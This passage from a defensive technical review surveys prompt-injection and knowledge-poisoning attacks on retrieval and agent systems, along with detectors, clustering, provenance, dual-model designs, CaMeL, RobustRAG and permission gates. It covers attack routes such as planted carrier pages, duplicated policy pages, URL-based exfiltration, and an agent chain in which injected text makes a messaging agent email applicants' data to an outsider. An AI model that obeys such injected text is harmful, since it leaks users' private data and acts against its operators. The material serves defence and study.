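That gives 1,200 cases for each of three retrievers: BM25, latent semantic analysis (LSA), and a hybrid that averages the BM25 and LSA scores. LSA is an older method that treats words as related if they tend to occur in the same documents. The table gives exposure@10 without and then with quarantine.

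| Page type | BM25 (%) | Hybrid (%) | LSA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title stuffing | 100 / 8.3 | 100 / 8.3 | 98.3 / 8.0 |
| Doorway | 100 / 23.0 | 98.7 / 23.3 | 84.7 / 20.7 |
| Near duplicate | 76.3 / 19.7 | 68.0 / 16.3 | 59.0 / 13.3 |
| Hidden metadata | 100 / 12.3 | 99.7 / 12.3 | 96.0 / 13.0 |
| All | 94.1 / 15.8 | 91.6 / 15.1 | 84.5 / 13.8 |

Quarantine removed about five in six exposures with every retriever. It lowered nDCG@10 by at most 0.0018 on an unattacked copy of the collection. The four cases for each query are related, so Zhou and colleagues treated each query as a single observation when estimating uncertainty. For BM25, exposure fell by 78 percentage points, with a deliberately cautious 95% interval of 63 to 94.

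Exposure after quarantine also depended on the type of instruction. With the hybrid retriever, it was still 50% for instructions phrased like a question about sentiment and 48% for conversational requests. Both resemble ordinary text, so the instruction signal has little to detect.

On the test queries, SearchInject withheld 0.59% to 0.65% of clean pages, depending on the retriever. This exceeds the 0.5% limit because a threshold that meets a limit on one sample may not meet it on another. If the errors fall evenly across the ranking, a rate of 0.6% means that about 6% of questions lose at least one of their first ten passages. The errors may also be concentrated on one source. The staff assistant could lose all of the IT department's help pages while the average remained 0.6%, so Zhou and colleagues recommend monitoring false quarantine by source.

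### Comparing the signals

Zhou and colleagues also tried screening with one signal at a time. The table gives averages over the three retrievers.

| Policy | Exposure@10 (%) | Change in nDCG@10 on clean pages |
|---|---|---|
| Search abuse only | 14.4 | −0.1113 |
| Instruction likelihood only | 41.7 | −0.0071 |
| Joint score | 14.9 | −0.0014 |

Screening for search abuse alone kept out as many planted pages as the joint score, but lowered the retrievers' average nDCG@10 by almost a quarter. Good pages also tend to have the query's words in their titles, so this signal can't easily distinguish them from keyword-stuffed ones. Screening for instructions alone did little harm to retrieval quality but left far more planted pages in the context.

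This comparison doesn't establish that the joint score is better when each policy withholds the same share of clean pages, because the three policies withheld different shares. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test the three signals without the interaction terms, so a simpler model might do just as well.

Lowering the rank of risky pages instead of withholding them had inconsistent results. It reduced exposure to 8.3% with the hybrid retriever, but also lowered nDCG@10 by 0.062. With BM25, exposure was still 87.8%.

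### No evidence yet on hijacks

SearchInject's results concern only exposure. In a follow-up with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, Zhou and colleagues tested quarantine on 104 planted pages that had reached the hybrid retriever's top five. Quarantine removed 83 of them. But they confirmed no hijacks in either model even without quarantine, so the test can't show whether quarantine prevents hijacks. Four cases in each condition were too ambiguous to judge, and they settled the final scoring rules after seeing preliminary labels.

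The exposure results may not carry over to a current system either. None of the retrievers was a modern embedding model. All four page types appeared in training, so the test used new queries and instructions in familiar kinds of page. The attacker also didn't adapt to the defence. A carrier with one of Chang and colleagues' optimised prefixes might show few signs of search abuse, because it doesn't need to repeat the query's words.

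Other teams can't yet check the results because Zhou and colleagues say the original records and trained model are unavailable. The design is still useful to a builder, who could train a new model on the company's own documents and keep some page types out of the training data for testing.

### Classifiers that read the passage

Many teams would start with a ready-made classifier such as Prompt Guard, which reads each text without the user's question. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) argues that this causes false alarms, because "Delete all previous output" is harmless in a disk tool's manual but suspicious in a news article. The paper's detector, nokast-secureRAG, is a language model with half a billion parameters that reads the question and the retrieved text together, writes a short explanation, and labels the text safe,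 suspicious or malicious.

Rai had one large model write 5,233 examples and a second one relabel them without seeing the original labels. He trained and tested the detector on the 95% of examples on which the two agreed. He also built 120 pairs in which the same sentence appears once in a harmless text and once as an attack. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs for which a detector labelled both texts correctly.

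| Detector | Attacks found (%) | Clean texts flagged (%) | Both texts in a pair correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 68.8 | 12.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7 | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| Prompt Guard (86M) | 90.0 | 69.0 | 9.2 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 88.8 | 7.0 | 54.2 |
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4 | 2.6 | 75.0 |

Reading the question helped the detector less than one would expect from these figures. When Rai hid the question, nokast-secureRAG still found 98.7% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of clean texts. A team could therefore run a detector like this at indexing, before any question is asked, and lose little accuracy on data of this kind.

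The high scores are probably due partly to the test data, which came from the same model as the training data and reused some of the same attack templates. Rai didn't test the detector against an adaptive attacker. The detector also found only 0.7% of 300 false passages from PoisonedRAG, because they contained no instructions. Checking one text took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, which is acceptable during indexing but slow for an assistant that has to answer quickly.

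A detector's score on one kind of text is a poor guide to its score on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured false alarms on the results agents get from their tools, and *LongPIBench* (2026) measured them on long documents. The next table combines both papers' results with Rai's.

| Detector | Clean text tested | Flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | Web pages | 0.5 |
| ProtectAI v2 | Emails | 1.2 |
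| ProtectAI v2 | Rai's retrieved texts | 7.0 |
| ProtectAI v2 | Tool results, AgentDojo benchmark | 30.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | Tool results, τ-bench benchmark | 66.9 |
| Prompt Guard 2, two models | Tool results, AgentDojo benchmark | 0.6 and 0.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | CVs for screening | 41 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Emails to summarise | 95 |

In tests on web pages, ProtectAI v2 raised a false alarm on one page in 200. On the agent benchmark AgentDojo, its false alarms would stop 69% of tasks if the software halted at each one. Prompt Guard 2, by contrast, raises almost no false alarms on tool results but a great many on long documents. The older Prompt Guard rarely flagged clean long documents but missed between 42% and 98% of the attacks in three of the tasks.

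Detection rates vary as widely. ProtectAI v2 found 88.8% of Rai's attacks but only 8% of the indirect injections in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tests detectors on unfamiliar data. A detector from the company Deepset found 99.8% of those indirect injections, but it also flagged 82.4% of clean text. Results also varied when one general-purpose model was used as the detector. Across four wordings of the prompt, it found between 11% and 93% of indirect injections and flagged between 1.4% and 18.9% of clean text.

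Many of the false alarms are predictable. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 5.7% on clean retrieved text for a defence with several parts. Most came from legitimate text that reads like instructions, such as technical documentation describing commands. An expenses policy also contains instructions, so the staff assistant's most useful passages may be among those most likely to be quarantined.

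### Ten carriers among 100,000 passages

Suppose the company's index has 100,000 passages, ten of which are carriers. A detector that catches 80% of carriers and withholds 0.6% of clean passages will withhold 8 carriers and about 600 clean passages, so only 1.3% of the withheld passages are carriers.

In general, if p is the share of passages that are carriers, d the detection rate and f the rate of false quarantine, then

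share of quarantined passages that are carriers = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

The next table applies this to the same index, using the rates from Rai's test for the last three rows.

| Detector | Carriers caught | Clean passages withheld | Carriers among those withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% detection, 0.6% false quarantine | 8 | 600 | 1.3 |
| nokast-secureRAG | 10 | 2,600 | 0.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 9 | 7,000 | 0.1 |
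| Prompt Guard (86M) | 9 | 69,000 | 0.01 |

In Rai's test, about 97% of the texts that nokast-secureRAG labelled malicious were attacks, because nearly half of all the test texts were. In the company's index, where one passage in 10,000 is a carrier, only 0.4% of the passages flagged by the same detector are carriers. Even one passage in 10,000 is high compared with the web survey's one affected page per 100,000 URLs.

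Quarantine can still be worthwhile when most of the withheld passages are clean. Losing 600 passages out of 100,000 may do little harm if other documents contain the same information, while one hijack could do serious damage. But an alarm doesn't prove that a passage's author did something wrong, and a single alarm isn't enough reason to block a source automatically. For half of its alarms to be correct, a detector that catches 80% of malicious passages could withhold only about one in 12,500 clean ones.

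Reviewing the alarms is feasible at indexing, when a person spending two minutes on each could check all 608 in about 20 hours and permanently restore the clean passages. At query time, an assistant that answers 1,000 questions a day with ten passages each would withhold about 60 clean passages daily, often the same ones. The software should store each reviewer's decision and reuse it until the document changes.

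The two missed carriers matter more if they come from the same attacker. Someone who plants ten carriers may need only one to get through. If the detector has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, it catches all ten only 11% of the time. An attacker who can download the detector may get more carriers through by testing them on it first.

### Passages that resemble one another

When attackers plant several passages for one question, the passages tend to be alike, which gives defenders another clue. In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) measured an average similarity of 0.976 between planted passages for MS MARCO questions and 0.309 between legitimate ones. RAGDefender, their defence against knowledge poisoning, uses this difference in two stages.

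First, it estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted. If one passage should be enough to answer the question, it splits the results into two groups by similarity. It then finds the five most distinctive words in the results. If more than half of the passages contain at least three of those words, it assumes the larger group is planted. Otherwise, it assumes the smaller group is. For questions that combine several passages, it counts the passages that are unusually similar to the rest.

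Second, RAGDefender selects which passages to withhold. If it estimates that N passages are planted, it takes the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs, which is the number of pairs that N passages can form (six for four passages). It scores each passage using the squared similarities of the pairs the passage belongs to, then withholds the N highest-scoring passages. It needs no training or extra calls to a language model, and took about 0.8 seconds per question on an ordinary processor.

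Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender on Natural Questions with four planted passages for every legitimate one. The attack success rate (ASR), here the share of answers that contained the attacker's false answer, fell from 89% to 2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two earlier defences reduced it to 69% and 24%. But the result depends on the rest of the system. In a RAG design called BlendedRAG, with six planted passages for every legitimate one, RAGDefender reduced the ASR on MS MARCO only from 87% to 78%.

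It also worked when attackers tried to avoid detection. On MS MARCO, it cut the ASR of planted passages written to be less alike from 97% to 15%. Kim and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work and acknowledge that planted passages are not guaranteed to form a cluster. Performance could also become inconsistent when the system retrieved more than ten passages.

RAGDefender removes much legitimate text during an attack. In one test with 20 planted passages and five legitimate ones, it caught 94% of the planted passages and estimated an average of 21.4 planted passages. These figures imply that it also withheld two or three legitimate passages. With no attack, it kept the passage containing the answer 97% of the time.

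RAGDefender could make more errors on a company's files than it did in the Natural Questions test. Each question there had one honest passage with the answer and four irrelevant ones, so the honest passages rarely agreed. If a company's expenses policy also appears in the staff handbook and on the intranet, the three copies will look like a group of planted passages. The second clean copy of the database that reduced attack success for Pereira and colleagues could therefore trigger RAGDefender.

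Clustering also suits knowledge poisoning better than prompt injection, because a single injected passage can be enough to hijack the model, and it has no near copies for clustering to detect. Kim and colleagues tested planted instructions to refuse or to give biased opinions and found an attack success rate of at most 5%, but they used twice as many planted passages as honest ones rather than a single one.

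### Ranking by source

The finance department is a better authority on expenses than a hotel, whatever their documents contain. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a reliability weight for its type of source:

score = similarity × reliability

The source weights were chosen by judgement and range from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.90 for government pages to 0.40 for user posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A passage's score is its similarity multiplied by its source's weight, so a government page with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.45 and ranks above a user post with a similarity of 0.8, which scores 0.32.

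The test used 120 health documents, ten of which contained planted false claims, and ten questions, with five documents admitted for each question. Precision@5 rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The adversarial hit rate, the share of admitted documents that were planted, fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 documents admitted across all questions. The rate fell on four questions, stayed the same on four, and rose on two.

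After reranking, all ten questions still had at least one planted document in the top five, so exposure@5 didn't improve. A weight only moves a document down the list, so a planted document stays in the top five if too few trusted documents compete with it. On the two questions that got worse, the weights probably pushed down harmless blogs or posts and made room for a planted document.

These conditions also favoured the defence, because every planted document was correctly labelled as user-generated or AI-generated text. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that an attacker who can choose the label would escape the penalty, and in a further test, planted documents with false labels were harder to suppress. Ten questions and one small collection are also too little evidence to estimate the method's benefit reliably. Lowering a source's weight doesn't guarantee its exclusion,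 so an operator who wants to exclude it altogether would need to restrict the search.

### What provenance can establish

Provenance is the record of where a document came from and what has happened to it since. For the expenses policy, it could include the account that uploaded each version, the person who approved it, and the date of every change. The ingestion software should create this record from the login and the upload channel, because anyone can write "Finance department" in a document's author field.

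A digital signature makes the record harder to forge. The finance department signs a version of the policy with a private key, and the software can later check that the text hasn't changed since. The signature can't prove that the policy's deadline is correct, or that nobody had taken over the signer's account. A signed document can also contain an instruction that the signer copied from elsewhere without noticing.

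In SearchInject, when Zhou and colleagues added a simulated source marker to the three signals, the detector caught every planted page in the calibration set. They left the marker out of the main system because it came from how they had built the test and revealed which pages they had planted. A real attacker's document wouldn't have such a label.

Provenance labels can also go into the context. Ahmed and colleagues labelled each part of the context by origin, told the model that retrieved text can't override the operator's rules, and scanned retrieved passages for common injection phrases. Together these steps reduced ASR from 71.4% to 51.8% and blocked or altered 1.3% of harmless queries. These figures are only a rough guide because they cover direct as well as indirect attacks and the paper's sample counts don't add up. The labels work only if the model follows them, whereas quarantine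 and search restrictions run in ordinary software before the model reads anything.

### When someone edits or copies a trusted page

If an attacker adds an instruction to the expenses policy, a reliability weight for the page would raise the rank of that instruction along with the answer. The same would happen if the instruction were in a colleague's comment that shares a passage with the policy.

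The software can avoid this by recording provenance for each part of a page instead of the whole page. It would then attribute the comment to the person who wrote it. When someone changes the policy itself, the software can keep serving the last approved version until a second person approves the new one. This delays genuine corrections, so it makes most sense for pages that many people rely on and that rarely change.

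An attacker can also copy the policy, add an instruction and save the result on the shared drive. The copy answers the question almost as well as the original, so the retriever ranks it highly and a relevance filter keeps most of it. In SearchInject's test, near duplicates of this kind still reached the context in 13% to 20% of cases after quarantine. Zhou and colleagues suggest that provenance or information about groups of duplicates might help, but they didn't test either.

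A system could use both by grouping near-identical passages and admitting only the copy from the source with the tightest control over editing. For the expenses question, that source is the finance department's own page. This would also reduce unneeded text by removing harmless copies. It would fail if the original isn't in the index, or if the attacker changes the copy enough to escape the grouping.

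Text can also gain trust by being copied. If an employee pastes part of the hotel's brochure into the company handbook, the record shows a trusted author and a trusted page. An assistant that saves its own summaries to the index can likewise make text from any source it has read appear trusted. A cautious rule is to give each summary the trust level of its least trusted source, but the software can apply this rule only if it recorded which sources went into the summary. It usually has no such record for text that a person pasted.

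Quarantine gives attackers another reason to edit a trusted page. An attacker could add a comment that looks like an obvious injection, causing the software to withhold the passage with the real policy and refill its place with something less relevant, such as the old newsletter. The comment would not reach the model, but the employee might get an outdated deadline. If the software has kept the last approved version of the passage, it can use that instead.

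## Limiting exposure when agents search and read web pages

Filters and source checks lower the chance that any one search brings a page with injected instructions into the context. But a search agent may run dozens of searches for one task, choosing the queries, the pages to open and the tools to call, so a small risk per search can become large over the whole task.

### How exposure adds up

The earlier formula for exposure over k passages also applies to searches. If each search has an independent probability e of retrieving a carrier, exposure after n searches is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

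| Searches | Exposure at 2% per search (%) | Exposure at 0.5% per search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 18 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 45 | 14 |
| 100 | 87 | 39 |

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for developers who give Claude access to the web, estimates one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for research that compares several things. Developers can cap the number of searches in a turn, which is everything the model does before it returns its answer. However, a turn can span several requests to Anthropic's servers, and searches that Claude ran from its own code in an earlier request don't count towards the cap, so the total can exceed it.

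Searches within one task aren't fully independent, because they concern the same subject and often return the same pages. If half of the 30 searches only repeated earlier results, exposure would be 26% instead of 45%. However, an attacker who targets the subject gets a new chance each time the agent rewords its query.

The 2% figure is an illustration. At the web survey's rate of one affected page per 100,000 URLs, an agent that read 300 different pages per task would encounter an injected instruction in about 0.3% of tasks. The rate could be far higher in a mailbox or shared drive that someone has targeted.

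A carrier also stays in the context after the search that found it. Unless the software removes it, the model reads it again at every later step, including when it decides whether to send an email.

### Queries and links the user never chose

To answer the expenses question, the staff assistant might search the company's files for "travel claim form" and "exchange rate foreign receipts", then look up a hotel's invoice page on the web. A carrier that copies the employee's question matches these queries less well, as Chang and colleagues found with their email agent. A document with sections on many travel topics could match several of the queries. An auditor therefore has to run the agent itself and log its queries, because replaying the users' questions measures exposure for searches the agent may never make.

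When an agent follows a link, the retriever doesn't score the new page, so a minimum score or a small k has no effect on it. Whoever wrote the link chose the page. A page can also contain search terms that the agent uses in its next query, and an attacker may have written the page that best matches them.

Operators can limit exposure by restricting which sites the agent may visit. Anthropic's search tool accepts a list of either allowed or blocked domains. An entry can include a path, so an operator could allow a site's help pages but not its forum. The operator should apply the same list to whatever tool opens pages, or the agent could follow a link from an allowed page to any other site. Even then, the agent can read comments that strangers post on allowed pages.

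### Snippets, excerpts and whole pages

A search tool can give the agent a snippet of each result, selected excerpts, or the whole page. The next table uses round numbers for a 5,000-word page (close to the average document length in BrowseComp-Plus) with one injected sentence at a random position.

| Given to the agent | Words | Chance of including the sentence (%) | Where an attacker would put it |
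|---|---|---|---|
| Snippet | 40 | About 1 | In the title, description or opening lines |
| Excerpts | 200 | About 4 | Beside text that matches the query |
| Whole page | 5,000 | 100 | Anywhere |

The low percentages apply only to attackers who don't know how the tool selects text. Like the relevance filters described earlier, excerpts let through injected text if it is about the question's subject. Snippets are the shortest but often don't contain the answer, so the agent opens the page. A sensible default is to show snippets first, return excerpts from the pages the agent opens, and make the whole page available only when the excerpts aren't enough.

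### Results filtered by code

In February 2026 Anthropic added another option, called dynamic filtering. Claude writes a short program that processes the search results, and only the program's output enters the context, whereas with the basic tool every result enters in full. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) compares the two on BrowseComp, which asks for one hard-to-find fact, and DeepsearchQA, which asks for many.

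| Test | Model | Basic search (%) | Dynamic filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, accuracy | Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| BrowseComp, accuracy | Opus 4.6 | 45.3 | 61.6 |
| DeepsearchQA, F1 | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6 | 59.4 |
| DeepsearchQA, F1 | Opus 4.6 | 69.8 | 77.3 |

Scores rose by 11 percentage points on average, and the models used 24% fewer input tokens. But Claude also has to write the filtering code, so the cost didn't always fall. When Anthropic weighted tokens by price, the cost fell for Sonnet 4.6 and rose for Opus 4.6.

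These are measurements of accuracy and cost. Anthropic's announcement reports no test with injected instructions and claims no security benefit. If all the input tokens were outside text and carriers were spread evenly through it, 24% less text would reduce exposure over 30 searches from 45% to about 37%. But input tokens also include the operator's instructions and text that the model reads repeatedly, so the real effect could be much larger or smaller.

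Filtering pages with code may reduce exposure, because a program that keeps only lines containing a price doesn't follow instructions in the page's text. But it will keep an injected sentence that contains a price, and the model may print part of a page to see its layout before writing the filter. If an instruction in that part hijacks the model, the model can write harmful code instead of a filter.

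It therefore matters where the code runs. *Dynamic Filtering* (Agarwal, 2026), a post for the search company Tavily, describes a version that works in any coding agent with Bash and Python, outside Anthropic's cloud sandbox. On a developer's own computer, such code might be able to read private files and passwords. An operator should run it in an isolated environment that contains neither and can connect only to the search service.

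Auditing Anthropic's tool is harder than auditing a company's own index. The tool returns each result's title and address in readable form and encrypts the text, so an auditor can list the pages a search found but can't check the returned text for a marker.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Even the best filter sometimes lets through a page containing injected instructions, so several designs give the model that reads outside text no means of acting on it.

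The software developer Simon Willison, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), proposed using two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. If an employee asks for a summary of a hotel's email, the system works like this:

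1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1, and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the result as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the employee.

An instruction in the email can distort the summary, but the model with the tools never reads it. This protection works only if the controller never passes free text from the quarantined model to the privileged one. Willison allows an exception for output that software can check, such as one label from a fixed set.

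Willison calls his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and the protection would fail if a later feature leaked text to the privileged model. The summary can also mislead the employee into, for example, pasting private data into a website.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, they describe six designs that follow this rule to different degrees, and argue that the designs suit agents built for one application better than general-purpose agents.

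Their map-reduce design fits retrieval well. A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted result, and a final step combines the results. In their example, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. Each call returns only whether its file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice, but a fake invoice would achieve the same thing, and the file can't affect how the system treats any other. The final step must attach the files without giving their text to a model that can send email, because that model could follow an injected instruction.

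### What a fixed output format lets through

The staff assistant could use such a reader on a hotel's invoice page and accept only an amount, a date and a link to the relevant company policy. The table also includes a free-text note for comparison.

| Field | What the software accepts | Possible values | Effect of a false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.01 to 500.00 | 50,000 | The employee claims too much or too little |
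| Date | One of the last 90 days | 90 | The claim appears late, or falls in the wrong month |
| Link | One of 20 approved addresses | 20 | The employee reads the wrong policy |
| Note | Up to 200 characters | Practically unlimited | A new instruction reaches the acting model |

An amount, a date and an approved link cannot contain an instruction, but any of them can be false. The format therefore restricts an attacker to knowledge poisoning instead of prompt injection, and the range of values the software accepts limits the damage. The operator can reduce the damage further by comparing the amount with the employee's card record.

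A short length limit is weaker protection than a strict format, such as a number. *Twin Agent* (2026) lets its reading model pass at most 100 or 200 characters to the acting model, depending on the benchmark, and a complete instruction fits easily into 200. The software must also enforce the format, because a prompt that asks for a number doesn't stop a hijacked reading model from returning a sentence.

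The approved list should contain complete addresses. If the software accepts any address on an approved site, a hijacked model can add private data to the end of an address, and the site receives that data when somebody opens the link. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes a demonstration of a similar weakness, in which hidden instructions on a documentation page made a coding assistant send code and cloud-account key data to an outside address. The service at that address was on the product's default list of permitted destinations.

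### Masking the untrusted parts of a web page

A web agent has to see a page to know where to click, so the model that chooses its actions can't be shielded from all web content. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) hide only the parts that third parties can write. The agent sees the menus, buttons and official text, with labelled placeholders in place of reviews, comments and advertisements. If it needs information from a hidden part, it queries a quarantined model that can return only a number, a date, a yes or no, or an option from a list.

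Nikolić and colleagues tested this on ten websites they built, with ten tasks on each. Three agents completed about as many tasks as they did with the pages fully visible, but the typical cost per task rose by 5% to 84%. About 15% of tasks cost less, probably because the agents had less clutter to read. In a separate test with injected instructions, no attack succeeded.

The guarantee assumes that the site's owner is honest and that every part of the page has the right label. Labelling GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand took 15 to 30 rules each. If an attacker has edited the official text of the expenses policy, the agent reads the injected instruction because that text is labelled as trusted.

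Restricted answers also rule out some tasks, such as quoting a review. *SPIDES* (2026) lets the quarantined model write free text, but hides that text from the acting model. In its tests, this design completed more tasks than restricted answers alone, but with default settings it asked a person for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task.

### CaMeL

In the dual-model design, the privileged model can use a stored value without seeing it. An injected instruction can therefore choose that value, such as the address for an email. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), which Willison welcomed as addressing a flaw in his own design, tracks where each value came from and checks it before use. A simplified program for the staff assistant might be:

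```
invoice = read_file("hotel invoice")
amount = reader("total charged", invoice)
submit_claim(employee, amount)
```

A planning model writes the whole program from the employee's request, before any model reads the invoice. An interpreter then runs the program and records the sources of every value. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies rules the operator wrote in code. A rule could require the payment account to come from the payroll record, or refer any amount above 300 to a manager. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an instruction that reaches the model reading the invoice can only change the value of a variable, because that model can't send instructions to the planning model.

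An attacker can still influence which of the planned steps run, but can't add a step that isn't in the program. For example, if the program sends large claims to a manager, an attacker can avoid that step by supplying a false low amount, such as 299.

Planning everything in advance is hard when the agent doesn't know what it will find. The planner needs a description of each tool's output format because it has to write code for data it will never see. For agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write all the loops and branches before anything reads a screenshot. Nikolić and colleagues consider this too inflexible for web tasks and designed their masking method to avoid it.

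### CaMeL with several agents

Many systems have one agent that divides a task among others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. In the demonstration, a coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent, summarised it, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained an injected instruction. The coordinator treated it as data but included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

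Chang and colleagues suspected a similar failure in their email tests, where one agent seemed to trust a request because another agent had sent it. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. Their interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

They tested this version, multi-CaMeL, on an existing agent benchmark adapted for several agents, with 949 attacked tasks per model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), the share of those tasks in which the attacker achieved their goal.

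| Model | ASR, no CaMeL (%) | ASR, CaMeL in each agent (%) | ASR, multi-CaMeL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zero successful attacks in 949 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the zero for unprotected GPT-5.5 doesn't show that it would resist an attacker who adapts. Flash Lite's low rate may just reflect limited ability, since it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks.

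CaMeL considerably reduces task completion, although *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. On 112 industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one further point for those two models. These tests used none of the optional rules on tool calls, which could block more legitimate actions.

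An operator using a strong model can either give up perhaps one task in seven or rely on the model to resist attacks nobody has tried yet. Giving up those tasks makes sense for an agent that pays invoices, but probably not for one that only answers questions.

### RobustRAG and its guarantee

None of these designs stops a planted passage from making an answer false. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which limits how much any one passage can influence the answer.

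1. The system retrieves ten passages. The model answers the question from each one separately, or replies that it doesn't know.
2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't raise its count.
3. The software drops keywords with low counts.
4. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

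For short answers, Xiang and colleagues kept a keyword if its count was at least min(0.2 × n, 3), where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. If all ten passages did, the keyword needs a count of at least 2. One planted passage can add only 1 to any count, so this rule drops a false deadline that appears nowhere else.

The guarantee is easiest to see for multiple-choice questions, where each passage counts as one vote. If the winning option leads the runner-up by more than m votes among the clean passages, m planted passages can't change the result. For example, if nine clean passages split 6 to 3 in favor of the correct deadline, one planted passage can at most narrow the vote to 6 to 4, whatever it contains and however much the attacker knows about the system.

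With one planted passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee that their method, RobustRAG, would answer correctly on 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of questions with short free-form answers. It often resisted attacks even on questions without a guarantee. On the short-answer questions, injected instructions succeeded in 66% to 97% of cases against two undefended 7-billion-parameter models, and in 5% to 15% with RobustRAG. The defense lowered accuracy without an attack by at most seven points and made answers take 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. A second version, which combines the model's word probabilities instead of keywords, did about as well.

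These models date from 2023, so the attack rates are weak evidence about current ones. The voting argument doesn't depend on the model's age, but it holds only when clean passages containing the answer clearly outnumber planted ones. The guarantee disappeared when half the passages were planted. It would also fail for the expenses question, where only two of the ten passages are relevant. If those two and one planted passage produce answers, n is 3 and the minimum count is 0.6, so every keyword passes, including the attacker's. At these settings, at least six passages must produce an answer before the software drops a word found in only one.

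RobustRAG conflicts with the advice to admit few passages. Its guarantees improved as the number of passages grew from two to 20, because it needs several sources that agree. It suits web questions with many independent sources better than questions about a company policy that exists in one place. An operator should also give each document only one vote, since a long malicious email split into many passages could otherwise outvote the legitimate documents.

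An operator can't check the guarantee for a live question, because the calculation requires clean passages and the correct answer. The guarantee also covers only the answer. If the model that reads a passage has tools, an injected instruction can cause harm before any counting begins.

### Why permissions still matter

Good retrieval and filtering reduce the number of hijacks, but permissions determine what a hijacked agent can do. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 tasks a day and is exposed to an injection in 45% of them. Even if it obeys only 0.2% of the injections, the lowest rate in Anthropic's benchmark results, it would be hijacked about once a day. At the 0.3% exposure estimated from the web survey, it would be hijacked about twice a year.

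If the assistant can only write answers, a hijack produces a bad answer, but if it can also read the employee's mailbox and open any web address, one hijack could leak years of correspondence. Under Willison's rule, a model that mixes outside text with private data may call only services trusted not to leak data, and may not produce outgoing links or images. The staff assistant could follow this rule by looking up hotel prices in a separate session that has web access but no company data and passes back only a number.

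Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent never have more access than its user, and preferably much less. Before the agent reads anything, the software can also disable every tool the task doesn't need. For example, an assistant answering a question about expenses needs a search tool but not one that deletes files.

Some systems check each action separately. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) places a gate between the agent and the operating system, and each approval covers only the exact command that will run. On a benchmark of 313 cases, the gate reduced attack success from 98.3% to 7.7% but also blocked 11.1% of legitimate actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) limits the permissions that one agent can pass to another. This lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points in a test with simulated human approvals.

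Real people are less reliable than simulated ones at reviewing approval requests. Willison expects users to click "OK" as fast as possible if an assistant asks them to approve everything, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions. An operator can limit requests to payments, messages to outsiders and other actions that are hard to undo. Each request should show the actual recipient and amount, because a summary written by a hijacked model could hide them.

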